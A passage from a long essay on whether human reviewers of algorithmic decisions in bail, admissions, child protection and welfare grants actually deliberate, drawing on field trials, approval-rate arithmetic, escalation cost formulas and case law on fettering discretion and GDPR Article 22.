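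The researchers wanted to compare the judge's accuracy with and without the score, but they could not observe what people who had to post cash bail would have done if released on a signature. Because they assigned cases at random, however, the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would have behaved well on release. If the judge releases ten more of these people in one group, she must have imposed bail unnecessarily on ten fewer. The same reasoning applies to people who would have committed a crime, so the researchers could estimate the difference between the two error rates without knowing either rate.

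The study found no significant difference in the accuracy of the judge's decisions with and without the score. Following the recommendation in every case would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who did not need it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this trial and other studies that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and that the evidence should ease fears of automation bias. The trial gives them some support, because the judge's decisions would have become less accurate if she had simply adopted the recommendations, and they did not. However, their review says that judges who received the score followed it 70 per cent of the time, whereas in Ben-Michael and colleagues' table that figure is how often the judge agreed with the recommendation when she had not seen it. When she had seen it, agreement rose to 75.5 per cent. Most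 of the agreement therefore came from the judge reaching the same answer independently. Seeing the score accounts for an increase of 5.6 percentage points, or about 50 of the 948 cases in which she saw it.

Those 50 or so cases could include good and bad changes that cancel out in the average. As Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*, the trial also covered a single judge. It is good evidence that this judge did not rubber-stamp the score, but weaker evidence about judges in general, and little evidence about officials who handle hundreds of files a day.

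In a larger trial in Utah, judges made this decision without meeting the defendant, relying on the charges, an officer's paragraph or two about the arrest and whatever criminal record they looked up. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from the trial, in which chance again determined whether the judge saw the score. The score recommended release but the judge demanded cash bail in 52.7 per cent of all cases when the judge did not see the score, and in 46.1 per cent when the judge did. Among cases where the score recommended release, judges demanded bail in about 80 per cent without seeing it and 72 per cent after seeing it. The Utah judges were therefore harsher than the score, unlike the Wisconsin judge, who was more lenient than hers.

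It is hard to tell whether the Utah judges were right to disagree with the score. In the group without the score, judges set bail for some people whom the score would have recommended releasing, and 14.0 per cent of those people were rearrested for a new offence within two years. The rate was 9.8 per cent among people for whom the judge and the score both favoured release. The judges may have noticed something the score missed. But Imai and colleagues caution that these raw figures cannot show what would have happened under the other decision, since bail can itself change whether someone is free to offend. In any case, judges who reject most release recommendations after reading a short file are acting independently, but they may not have thought much about each case.

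*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, found that about 90 per cent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the rest did better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the sample had only 62 judges. They report that the better judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances, while the worse ones tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address predicts little about misconduct. Letting reviewers override an algorithm therefore seems to help when they have relevant information and know how to use it.

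Accuracy is also a narrow way to judge an override. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied risk scores for sentencing in Virginia and found that judges were lenient towards young offenders despite their high scores. Measured by reoffending, this may look like a mistake, because young people reoffend more. But a judge may reasonably think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old, and a risk score leaves that out. The funeral claimant needed an official to deliberate in much the same way, by asking whether the number should decide the case. Judges also used this freedom in a worse way, departing from the score towards longer sentences for Black offenders. Over time they used the scores less, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were becoming dependent on them.

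Even before they had scores, judges did not always weigh every factor. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail, but appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. A reviewer who defers to software may therefore have deferred to a colleague before. In a bail experiment published in 2001, a simple two-factor rule best described the decisions of 75.5 per cent of participants.

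### Admissions officers and social workers

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a score influences a decision when nobody can say which decision is correct. A selective American university was using a model to score each applicant's predicted chance of admission from 1 to 10. The researchers built two models of about equal accuracy from slightly different past data. Their scores differed for 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants, and chance determined which model's scores the admissions officers saw.

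Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, officers admitted about 4.4 per cent when they saw the higher score and 4.0 per cent when they saw the lower. Officers who simply went by the score would have admitted more applicants when they saw the higher one, but the difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and it did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened.

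The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point, but not an increase from 4 to 5 per cent, which would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. In almost half the cases, the two scores were also only one step apart, so an officer had little reason to treat them differently. Lee and colleagues say that officers may have ignored the score or may have relied on it while discounting small differences, and that their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. They add that it does not show that officers provided the oversight that policies expect. The university used the score to direct officers' attention, never as a cut-off, and officers had essays and letters to read, so their job differed from that of a clerk who sees little more than a refusal on her screen.

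The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection. In the American county that Grimon and Mills studied, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. They had a few minutes for each report and investigated about 30 per cent. Grimon and Mills ran a trial with a sample of 4,681, in which they gave the teams access to a score for randomly selected families. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. Teams did not have to look at it, but did in at least 73 per cent of the decisions for which they had it.

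Children in the group with the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. The improvement did not come from investigating whoever scored highest. The teams' notes suggest that the score freed them from searching through a family's past records, and that they talked more about what the score left out, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed. The benefits came mostly in complicated cases, including those the workers had said they were unsure about.

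Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better with the score than the score would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the main result because legal and practical constraints prevented them from testing a group with no human decision-makers. The trial does show that software can prompt deliberation as well as replace it. However, these workers had information that the algorithm lacked, colleagues to argue with and full authority to decide. The score also estimated risk without recommending what to do.

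### Green's 41 policies

Governments have mostly assumed that human review works. Green collected 41 official documents, including laws, bills and guidance, that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, and often let people ask for a human to intervene afterwards. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion. The remaining seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", which usually means the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands it and considers other relevant information.

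Green concludes that policies requiring human oversight depend on something people cannot reliably do. An agency can easily satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Officials who have discretion to override an algorithm often use it badly, as when judges reject recommendations to release defendants. Stricter requirements also have problems. In some experiments, explanations of how an algorithm worked made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. Green also sees a contradiction in asking people to check a system that an agency bought because it was better at the task than they were.

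Green also objects on political grounds that a promise of human review makes a faulty system look acceptable, so officials approve software that they would otherwise have to fix or abandon. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court doubted the score's accuracy and fairness but was reassured by the judges' discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court's concerns about accuracy and fairness still apply.

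The later field evidence narrows the first objection. The Wisconsin judge did better than the recommendations she was free to reject, and the child protection teams used a score well. So some people can do what the policies require, at least when they have information that the software lacks and the authority to use it. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and he leaves open how much improvements in design could help.

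The null result in Wisconsin does not vindicate the policies either. They were supposed to improve decisions by pairing a person with an algorithm, but in that trial the pair did no better than a person alone. If a score leaves decisions as accurate as before, an agency needs some other reason to pay for it, such as speed or consistency. The result eases the worry that judges will simply defer to the algorithm, but it gives little support to the hope that judges and algorithms will correct each other's errors.

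Green's political objection applies even where reviewers are competent, because an agency can point to a good reviewer as a reason not to ask whether it should use the rule at all. In the funeral case, a conscientious official might overturn one refusal in ten, and the agency could cite those reversals to defend a threshold that still refuses the other nine claimants. The threshold would be harder to defend if everyone could see that the software had made all ten decisions. This is no reason for the official to stop overturning refusals, but her successes reflect her own work and are little evidence that the threshold is fair.

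### What an approval rate can show

A careful reviewer of a good automated system should agree with it most of the time, so frequent agreement doesn't by itself show that the reviewer isn't thinking. Yet agencies that want to prove their reviewers think tend to cite how often they approve the system's decisions, and so do the agencies' critics. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as effectively automated if the human agrees with the machine too often.

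Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and 20 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 16 of the 20 but also overturns 10 correct decisions, so she overturns 26 and approves 97.4 per cent. A reviewer who signs everything approves 100 per cent. A third reviewer overturns 26 decisions at random, perhaps because a manager told him he was agreeing too often, and he also approves 97.4 per cent.

| Reviewer | Wrong decisions caught | Correct decisions overturned | Approval rate | Wrong decisions at the end |
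|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 16 | 10 | 97.4% | 14 |
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| Overturns at random | about 0.5 | about 25.5 | 97.4% | about 45 |

The careful reviewer and the random one have identical approval rates, but the random reviewer leaves more than three times as many wrong decisions. He also does more harm than the colleague who never reads the files. A target for overrides would not distinguish him from the careful reviewer and might even create more reviewers like him. Even a good reviewer may achieve little if the system is already accurate. The careful reviewer catches 80 per cent of the system's errors, but she also overturns some of its many correct decisions, so the number of wrong decisions falls only from 20 to 14.

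For the same reason, the Polish clerks' approval rate of more than 99 per cent does not prove that they were careless, since careful clerks would also have approved almost all the profiles if almost all were right. Somebody would have to examine a sample of the files to find out.

An agency can test reviewers more efficiently by planting files with known mistakes in their ordinary work and removing those files before they affect anyone. If it plants 50 wrong refusals, the careful reviewer should catch about 40, the random reviewer about one, and the reviewer who signs everything none. The agency also needs to include files it knows are correct, or a reviewer could pass by overturning everything. Airports already run a similar test, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags to see whether screeners notice them.

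A software fault can unintentionally test whether reviewers catch errors. Lee and colleagues describe research on a child abuse hotline where the software sometimes displayed a wrong estimate of risk. Workers were less likely to follow the score in those cases, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The researchers would have missed this if they had looked only at how often workers agreed with the software.

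The kind of error the agency plants determines what it can learn about its reviewers. Refusals with the deposits added up wrongly would show whether reviewers check sums. To test whether they consider the purpose of the threshold, the agency could plant a refusal with a correct total and a bank statement that shows R1,000 going to an undertaker. Even that would not be conclusive, since a reviewer might have memorised an instruction to look out for undertakers. Somebody at the agency must also decide beforehand that the refusal is wrong. The South African government counted gifts as financial support, so it might have marked the refusal as correct.

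Even where people disagree about the right answer, the agency can test how much the software influences its reviewers. It can hide the output in a random sample of cases, as the Wisconsin researchers did, or have reviewers reach their own view before they see it. If their decisions are the same either way, they are not simply copying the software, although they could still be deciding without much thought. Time records are useful mainly for showing that a reviewer did not deliberate. Nobody can weigh a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, but spending ten minutes on one doesn't prove that the reviewer thought about it. To find that out, the agency has to ask reviewers for their reasons and check whether these address the facts of the case.

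### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who can do little to improve a decision may still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of the same name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

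One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover control. Much of the public discussion focused on their errors, but Elish draws attention to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude and then returned control to them in an emergency.

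Green's example of the pattern in government is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police detained a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies that produced the system said the police had investigated improperly. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but thinks the people who chose to use such a system bear more of the responsibility.

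The idea can also lead people to excuse operators too readily. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, although federal investigators criticised its safety culture. Vasquez failed in her duty to watch the road, but Uber was also at fault because it had given one person the job of monitoring a car that rarely required her to intervene, when decades of research on automation suggested that her attention would drift.

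Adensamer and colleagues observe that officials who review automated decisions usually keep the final responsibility for them but have no say in whether or how their employer uses the software. If the grants agency made an official approve 300 refusals a day, she would have about a minute and a half for each. Her screen would show a bank total and the threshold. If she approved the refusal of the funeral claimant and a newspaper took up the case, the agency could reply that a trained member of staff had reviewed it.

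The agency has provided someone to blame who is not answerable in Duff's sense. The official cannot defend counting the burial money, because she never knew about the burial and could not have found out in the time she had. If the screen had listed the payments and she had ignored one to an undertaker, the claimant could fairly hold her to account. But managers decided what appears on the screen and how many files she must clear, so they should answer for those decisions.

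## Designing review so that reviewers think

Managers control what reviewers see and how long they have for each file. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, list the usual remedies. Reviewers should reach their own view before they see the machine's output, see a range instead of a single figure, and give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Managers should keep workloads low enough to leave time for thought and audit a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed with the machine. Trials of these ideas mostly count how often people catch a machine's mistakes against a known right answer, which is easier than noticing that a correctly calculated refusal defeats the purpose of a grant.

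### Judging before the machine

The surest way to stop an official from copying the software's output is to hide it until she has recorded her own decision. In the grants office, she would read the application and the list of deposits, and decide without seeing the software's refusal. She would then see the refusal and could keep her answer or change it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, uses this sequence. Participants classify an aircraft, receive a recommendation described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and then confirm or revise their first answer.

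Reviewers who have their own view can still be influenced by the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, participants who saw the AI's estimate moved towards it, giving it nearly as much weight as their own independent estimate. With equal weights, someone who would have said 30 per cent and sees the AI's 50 will say 40. That compromise is sensible if both estimates are informed, but bad if the AI is simply wrong. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, and so may also have ignored it when it was right. An official who must either pay or refuse can't compromise in this way.

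*EduPanel* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Experts rated teaching videos and checked an AI system's ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts seldom changed their own ratings, whether the AI was wrong (21 per cent of 312 ratings) or right (17 per cent of 960). They usefully adopted the AI's view in 16 per cent of the cases where it was right. Where it was wrong, only 17 per cent of their changes were misdirected, or about 4 per cent of cases. They therefore took good advice more than four times as often as bad.

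Having an official judge a file before seeing the software's result saves no labour, because the official does the whole job and the software does it again. It makes most sense for the few files where a mistake would do the most damage.

### Prompts, ranges and reasons

Other designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, leave the output available but interrupt the official before she accepts it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation and gives examples such as checklists and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

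In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions in an experiment with 199 people. Some participants saw the suggestion only if they asked for it, some had to answer first, and some had to wait. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who received a suggestion with an explanation right away. But the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others, and participants liked the most effective designs least. An official who sees the same prompt 200 times a day also has a strong incentive to learn how to get past it.

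Participants also relied less on correct suggestions, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out, so the prompts may have made them warier of the AI in general. Such prompts also don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which none of three forcing designs reduced the bias from an AI's recommendations.

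Making a check easier may help more than requiring one. *AI Watchdog* also reports five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. An "Are you sure?" pop-up above a bank total adds effort but gives the official nothing to check. It would help more to list the deposits and their senders, show that the claimant received nothing else in six months, and put her phone number beside them.

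Showing uncertainty is useful when the software is estimating something. A statistical method called conformal prediction uses past cases with known outcomes to work out how many answers the software must list to include the right one, say, 95 per cent of the time. The software lists only "pay" or only "refuse" for a clear application, but may list both for a doubtful one. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) sends the ambiguous cases to people and derives the highest review cost at which this is worthwhile.

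Suppose software makes 60 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and each mistake costs 1,000. The agency sends the 150 most doubtful cases to officials, and 20 mistakes remain among the rest. Catching the other 40 would save 40,000, but if the officials get a tenth of their cases wrong, their 15 mistakes cost 15,000. The net saving is 25,000, so the agency gains as long as each review costs less than 25,000 ÷ 150, or about 167. This doesn't help in the funeral case, because the bank total is exactly R1,000 and has no range to show.

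Some systems let officials approve an output with one click but require a written justification to override it. This may discourage them from correcting mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task and were less likely to correct mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Requiring a written reason for either decision removes the imbalance. But if a useful sentence takes 45 seconds, 2,000 files need 25 hours of writing, and officials will soon paste in "deposits exceed threshold", which is true of every such refusal. A better prompt would require details specific to the file, such as who sent the largest deposit and where the money went.

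### A second pair of eyes

The *EduPanel* experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct outputs. They caught 29 per cent of the errors that were off by two points and 55 per cent of those off by four. If two such experts worked independently and either could object, they would catch 1 − 0.56², or 69 per cent, of the errors, but they would also object to 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, of the correct outputs.

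In 1,000 files with 50 errors, the pair would raise about 34 sound objections and 180 mistaken ones, compared with 22 and 95 for one expert, and someone would have to sort them. The calculation also assumes that the two reviewers miss different things, but two officials who see only a bank total will both miss the burial. An official who sees her colleague's decision first can also anchor on it. Discussion may help more than a second signature, as it seemed to in the child protection teams.

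Reviewers could also learn from planted errors if someone told them afterwards which ones they had missed. That requires somebody to know what counts as an error. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) found that this knowledge was missing in the everyday review work of eight university tutors, whom it followed for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and each had to comment on at least five conversations a week. They found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. As the term went on, they discussed the work less and less in their weekly meetings.

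After two months the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now choose which conversations to read, save some for later, discuss them with other tutors, message students and receive feedback on their own comments. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using what the tutors had written. Tutors particularly valued choosing and sharing conversations, and all but one reported a greater sense of mastery. But they rated the work somewhat less tolerable than before, perhaps because their other work increased towards the end of term. They used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the study measured their experience of the work, not how many errors they caught. If grants officials could choose their own files, they might enjoy the work more but leave the dull files unread.

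The tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave. One noticed that they had considered something a problem in one chat and the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that better interfaces can reveal such disagreements but cannot settle them, so somebody with authority has to choose the standard. Otherwise the choice falls to whoever is reviewing the conversation. Grants officials would be in the same position if nobody had told them whether burial money may count against a claimant.

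### Choosing which cases to escalate

An agency that lacks the resources to review every case carefully has to choose which ones to review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, observes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. In a common scheme, designers set two score thresholds, and software accepts applicants above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one and leaves the rest to people. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) tries to optimise this scheme.

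The costs suggest where to draw such lines. Let p be the chance that the machine's decision is wrong, h the chance that a reviewer's decision is wrong, C the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. Letting the decision stand costs p·C on average. Sending it to a person costs R, plus h·C because she can also be wrong. The agency should therefore escalate when

p·C > h·C + R,

or, dividing by C, when p > h + R/C. With C = 1,000, h = 0.10 and R = 30, it should escalate when p exceeds 0.13. A case with a 20 per cent chance of error costs 200 if nobody looks at it and 130 if somebody does.

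*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves an equivalent rule for software that reads financial documents and concludes that no single confidence threshold is best for every kind of error.

| Cost of an error (C) | Reviewer's chance of error (h) | Cost of review (R) | Escalate when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 30 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 30 | 0.103 |
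| 100 | 0.10 | 30 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 30 | 0.05 |

More accurate reviewers justify more review. Higher stakes do too, but they can't lower the threshold below h, the reviewer's probability of error. So if the machine is less likely to be wrong than the reviewer, the rule doesn't send her the case, however much is at stake. The rule treats h as the same for every case, but a reviewer may be very good at exactly the cases that the machine gets wrong.

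Wrongful refusals and wrongful payments also need different thresholds. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives a version of the rule that prices the two kinds of error separately, for the reviewer as well as the machine. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs 2,000, a wrongful payment costs 500, and reviewers are right 90 per cent of the time at a cost of 30 per case. Letting a refusal stand costs 2,000p. Reviewing it costs

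30 + 0.1 × [2,000p + 500(1 − p)] = 80 + 150p,

so the agency should escalate a refusal when p exceeds 0.043. The same calculation for a payment gives 0.354. An agency that used one confidence threshold for both would review too few refusals, too many payments, or both.

### A case the formula never sends

If software measures its confidence in applying the grant rule, p is practically zero for the funeral claimant, because R1,000 is clearly more than R624. Raising C makes no difference, because p times C is still practically zero, so even a free and infallible reviewer would never receive the file. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in legal drafting. A lawyer can check a citation that appears in an AI's draft, but to find a case that the software missed, she has to redo the research, because nothing in the draft points to it.

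One remedy is to keep the formula but change what p measures. Suppose investigators take a random sample of refusals in which a single deposit put the claimant over the limit, and find that 30 per cent of these claimants had nothing to live on. If a refusal counts as wrong whenever it leaves someone with nothing to live on, p for this group is 0.30 and the agency should escalate every case in it.

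Before a refusal took effect, the agency could also text the claimant to ask whether any of the money was a loan, was for someone else or had to pay for something like a burial. A "yes" would send the file to an official. This would reach the funeral claimant directly, but anyone can answer "yes". If a fifth of the 5.7 million people whose applications failed in March 2023 had done so, spending ten minutes on each file would have taken 190,000 hours, a month's work for about 1,200 people.

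An agency could use a narrower trigger, escalating every case in which one unusual deposit is about to stop a long-standing payment to somebody with no other known income. Buhle Sibya, for example, had received the grant for almost two years before a bank check ended it. The agency would need no explanation from the claimant, but it would miss a new applicant whose mother died in the month she applied.

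*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that priority should depend on an error's likelihood and impact, the cost of review, and whether the reviewer can do anything about the error. It is pointless to send a burial case to an official who is not allowed to phone the claimant or disregard the deposit.

Random sampling can find problems that nobody thought to write a trigger for. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated it for the American food benefit programme. When AI flags caught only 60 per cent of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if staff combined this with ordinary review. When the flags caught every detectable error, the numbers were 21 and 27, so ordinary review helped more when the flags missed more errors. The simulation assumed detection rates rather than measuring them with real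 caseworkers, and it covered only payment errors. A reviewer who checks whether a payment follows the rule would pass the funeral refusal as correct.

If officials do look for bad fits, a small sample is enough to reveal a common one. Suppose 5,000 of the 5.7 million unsuccessful applications involved burial money. Examining one in every thousand unsuccessful applications would take about 950 hours, or six people for a month, and the sample would include about five of the burial cases. If the officials recognise four out of five such cases, the chance of missing them all is less than 2 per cent. Nearly all the other 4,995 claimants would still have no money unless the agency then changed the rule or reconsidered their applications.

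### Thirty-eight seconds

If these triggers flag 2,000 cases a day and the agency has three reviewers working seven hours each, they have about 38 seconds for each case. In that time a reviewer can confirm that R1,000 is more than R624, but she can't phone anyone.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) put experts in psychology and computer science in a similar position. In four workshops, the experts had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found it ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. The experts then designed interfaces on paper and asked for clear responsibilities, insight into how the AI decides, a meaningful contribution to the result and contact with other reviewers.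 The researchers turned these requests into twelve design considerations, but a better interface would not give reviewers more time.

The philosopher Daniel Susser argues that some judgments take time however fast the judge is. In *Decision Time* (2022), he imagines a social media message that seems threatening until later posts reveal it is about a surprise party. A moderator who judges it at once can't take those posts into account because they don't exist yet. The funeral claimant's family may likewise wait ten days for relatives to arrive before paying the undertaker, so an official who reads the bank statement on the first day will find only an unspent R1,000.

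If a proper review takes ten minutes, the three officials can do 126 a day, about 6 per cent of the flagged cases. To review all 2,000 cases, the agency would need 48 officials. Darapaneni and colleagues say that an organisation with more actions than its reviewers can handle must buy more capacity or accept the losses.

An agency that keeps its three reviewers has to give them fewer cases. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* shows that it should choose those with the largest expected saving, and that each additional review then brings a smaller gain. A quick first look might improve the selection. At 15 seconds each, the reviewers would need more than eight hours to glance at all 2,000 files, which would leave time for only 76 full reviews. These would catch more bad refusals than 126 full reviews of files chosen at random only if bad refusals were at least 1.7 times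 as common among the 76 as among all the files. A glance might achieve this if the screen lists the deposits, but it can't if the screen shows only the total.

The agency could instead shorten every review. *Queue &amp; AI* (2026) models this choice by putting a price on each minute of a reviewer's attention, because other cases are waiting. If a review lasts r minutes, its expected cost is

θr + pCe^(−κr),

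where θ is the price of a minute and κ is how quickly attention removes the remaining risk. Reviewing is worthwhile only if p exceeds θ/(κC). Take C = 1,000 and κ = 0.3, so that each minute removes about a quarter of the remaining risk. If a minute costs 6, cases with a risk above 0.02 deserve attention, and one with a risk of 0.2 deserves nearly eight minutes. If a longer queue raises the price to 30, the threshold rises to 0.10 and the same case gets just over two.

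An agency under pressure should do fewer full reviews rather than give every file a glance. A glance is useful in proofreading, where every minute catches a few more mistakes, but in the burial case 38 seconds of attention achieve nothing, while one phone call settles most of the matter. The agency can also shorten full reviews, for instance by having software collect the bank statement and the claimant's explanation beforehand. At four minutes a case, the same three officials could handle 315 cases.

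If the agency will neither hire more officials nor send them fewer cases, it has to stop claiming that they consider each flagged refusal. It can truthfully say that software decides and an official checks the sum. The time the agency saves may also become time that someone else has to spend, which Susser calls displacement. The funeral claimant, for example, could go weeks without money while she waits for an appeal.

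### Reflection or slower agreement

A prompt can make reviewers take longer without making them think. Suppose 20 of 100 refusals are wrong, and officials normally overturn five of the wrong ones and four of the correct ones. If they take twice as long with the prompt but make the same decisions, it has only slowed them down. If they now overturn ten wrong refusals and 30 correct ones, they have become more suspicious but not much more discerning. If they overturn 12 wrong refusals and still only four correct ones, they are checking better.

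Reviewers who check files more carefully may still not deliberate. An agency could test for deliberation with pairs of files that differ in one fact. In one pair, a deposit of R1,000 puts both claimants over the limit, but one paid an undertaker and the other bought a television. Both are ineligible under the rule. Officials who refuse both in the same words have probably not considered what the money was for. But an official might refuse both and write that the burial left the claimant with nothing, and that she is still applying the threshold because the agency can't verify thousands of burials. She has deliberated and reached the same result as the software, so an agency that looked only at decisions could not tell her apart from a colleague who never read the file.

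A grants agency could adapt the design of *Think Before You Accept* (2026) for a trial that also collects reasons. The researchers randomly assigned students to two groups. Both groups accepted or rejected eight AI writing suggestions, and one also briefly justified each choice. The final comparison included 129 students. The agency could randomise its officials in the same way and add a third group with ten minutes a file and permission to phone claimants. Readers who did not know which group an official was in would judge whether her reasons dealt with the facts of the case. Investigators would separately find out what the claimants had to live on.

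If officials who write reasons take longer but use the same stock phrase for the undertaker and the television, the prompt has only made them agree more slowly. If only the group that can phone treats the two cases differently, the officials lacked information and time rather than a reminder to think. The trial should last for months, because the tutors' interest in their review work faded within a term. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes similar studies, which observe whether overseers detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override them accurately. Such studies would cost an agency much more than ticking a box to confirm that its officials have had training and can press a stop button.

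## What the law requires of the human in the decision

An agency is more likely to pay for such a trial if the law requires its reviewers to do more than tick a box. Courts considered how far officials may follow a fixed rule long before anyone regulated software, and their answer still binds government agencies in Britain, Australia and other countries with a similar legal tradition.

### Something new to say

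When a statute gives an official discretion, she may adopt a policy for using it, but she must not apply that policy with a closed mind. Lawyers call this the rule against fettering discretion. The leading English case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), concerned a ministry that could help businesses pay for equipment but refused to contribute to any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen, which had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders costing just under £20 each, challenged the refusal and lost. Lord Reid accepted that a ministry with a great many similar applications may have a policy precise enough to be called a rule, provided it is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say".

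The law does not require a human to consider every case. An agency could let software refuse every claimant above a threshold and still comply, if an official reads objections and has the power to make exceptions. But an agency that gives claimants no way to raise circumstances such as a burial does not comply, because it has in effect decided not to listen to objections.

The rule also protects people only where the official has a choice. An official applying a threshold set by the legislature has no discretion to fetter, but a court can intervene if the agency adopted the threshold as a convenient way of applying a broader test. In the Australian case *Green v Daniels* (1977), Karen Green had left school and claimed unemployment benefit before Christmas. The department refused all school-leavers until the summer holidays ended, since many of them might go back to school. Justice Ninian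 Stephen held that, under the statute, her eligibility depended on whether she was out of work, willing to work and looking for it, and that the department could not use a calendar date instead.

The South African grant's regulations set the R624 limit, but they did not provide for treating every bank deposit as income. On Stephen's reasoning, the bank total is like the end of the school holidays because both are easy to check and often coincide with the facts on which the legal test depends.

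A later Australian case shows how requiring a mental process for a decision can work against the citizen. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer entered details into a template, and the computer produced a letter that appeared to say that a payment of about A$839,000 would settle the taxpayer's debt, including interest. He paid, and the tax office then asked for the interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter had not cancelled the interest, because a decision requires a mental process and nobody had considered whether to waive it. Justice Duncan Kerr, dissenting, pointed out that agencies increasingly make decisions without any human mental process. On the majority's view, an agency that automates more of its work may make fewer decisions that citizens can hold it to.

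### Article 22 and the score that decides

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects people when no human has considered their case. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

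A benefit claimant has usually not signed a contract, so her protection depends on the law that authorises the automation. Article 22 requires that law to contain "suitable measures" to safeguard her, but doesn't list them. Section 31a of Germany's code of social administrative procedure is a good model. It lets an authority decide entirely by machine if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the claimant reports and the automated process would not have picked up. A German official who learned of the burial would therefore have to consider it, but could still count the money as income.

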